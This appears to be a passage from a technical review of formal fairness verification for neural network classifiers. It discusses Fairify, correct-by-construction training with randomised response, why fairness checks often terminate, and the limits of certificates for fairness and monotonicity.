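*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) computes an upper bound on how much the scores of two similar people can differ, rather than a yes-or-no answer. Two people are similar if a weighted distance between them is at most ε. Linear constraints enclose all such pairs, and a mixed-integer linear program computes the bound. The bound holds for the whole domain, but similar people may still be assigned different classes, as in the (ε, δ) version of global robustness.

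### Fairness by construction

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to avoid verifying the trained network by starting with a fair network and training it in a way that preserves fairness. They contrast Fairify's failure to certify any of the 25 trained networks with its results on six of their own before training, all of which it certified over the whole domain in 2 to 38 minutes each.

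The six networks have 124 hidden units each, so they are not unusually small. They are probably easy to certify because their weights are close to 0; Zhang and Sun, for example, suggest weights of about ±0.00005. The effect of an attribute then shrinks from layer to layer until it almost disappears, and the network gives nearly everyone the same score. The initial census network has an accuracy of 75.4%, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone. The comparison therefore shows that nearly constant networks are easy to certify, but it provides little evidence about networks that have learned something.

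(Zhang and Sun also write that Fairify falsified 15 parts of the domain for one of the 25 networks and needed 178 minutes for 21 parts. In Biswas and Rajan's results, those 15 parts are proofs of fairness, and 178 seconds is the average time per part.)

During training, Zhang and Sun use randomised response, a technique that survey researchers developed to protect people's answers. The protected attribute in each training record keeps its true value with some probability and otherwise changes to a different value chosen at random. If there are two groups and the probability is ½, the attribute carries no information, so training does not systematically lead the network to use it. Zhang and Sun calculate the probability that makes the relevant weight updates average to 0.

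An average change of 0 does not guarantee fairness after every step. Suppose the score is x + w·a, where a is the protected attribute (0 or 1) and w starts at 0. If a training step raises or lowers w by 0.01 with equal probability, the average change is 0, but w is no longer 0 after the step. The decision now depends on the attribute for anyone whose x is close enough to the cutoff. Zhang and Sun's theorem establishes only that the updated network is "expected to be" fair, but they treat this as a guarantee in their next proposition. They point out that larger samples make large deviations less likely, but small deviations can still occur.

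After training, they changed the protected attribute of every person in the test data, and the predicted class did not change in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point, except on COMPAS, where it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Fairify could have proved that the class never changes for any input, but they did not run it on the trained networks. A simpler way to guarantee this kind of fairness, without a verifier, is to set all weights leaving the protected attribute to 0.

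The same test gives an idea of how many people the violations affect. In networks with ordinary training, changing the attribute changed the predicted class for 3% to 4% of people in the census data, 10% in COMPAS, 12% to 13% in the credit data and 16% in the bank data. For gender in the law-school data, the figure was 74%, which is surprising because Zhang and Sun's fair network was just as accurate. The census figures suggest that a network can have violations in most parts of its domain but treat most real people consistently.

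### Why many checks finish

Checking whether changing an attribute can change the class is coNP-complete, but several features make these problems easier than the worst case. The datasets in Fairify's experiments have only 13 to 20 attributes, and the two people being compared differ only in the protected attribute, so the second adds just one variable to the search. Many attributes have few possible values, so a verifier can divide the domain into parts in which most units are always on or always off. The search also ends at the first violation, and violations are common in these networks. On the census data, Fairify usually examined less than 1% of the 16,000 parts before time ran out, but it often found a violation.

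All 22 networks that Fairify settled were unfair, so its speed is weak evidence of how long a proof of fairness takes. At the pace of the first run, checking all 16,000 parts of one undecided census network would have taken about 24 days, although many computers could share the work. Complete proofs were more common for networks trained in preparation for them, as in the work of Liu and colleagues and of Khedr and Shoukry. This fits the theory, in which every violation has a short proof but fairness may not have one.

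### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to the chosen definition and domain. In Fairify's tests, the domain is a box, so it includes combinations of features that no real person has. One reported counterexample is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. The census data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so changing only a person's sex can create an impossible person. Such cases can make a network fail the check even if it treats all real people fairly, but they do not invalidate a proof of fairness.

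The choice of protected attributes matters as much. A certificate for race does not cover sex, and it does not rule out the use of proxies for race, such as country of birth. The choice of similarity measure can also change the result, as it did for the law-school networks.

Monotonicity certificates similarly depend on the choice of rule. Liu and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays and required that the estimated probability of disease never fall as the number of follow-up examinations rises. Doctors have to judge whether this rule is right, because the verifier proves only that the network obeys it.
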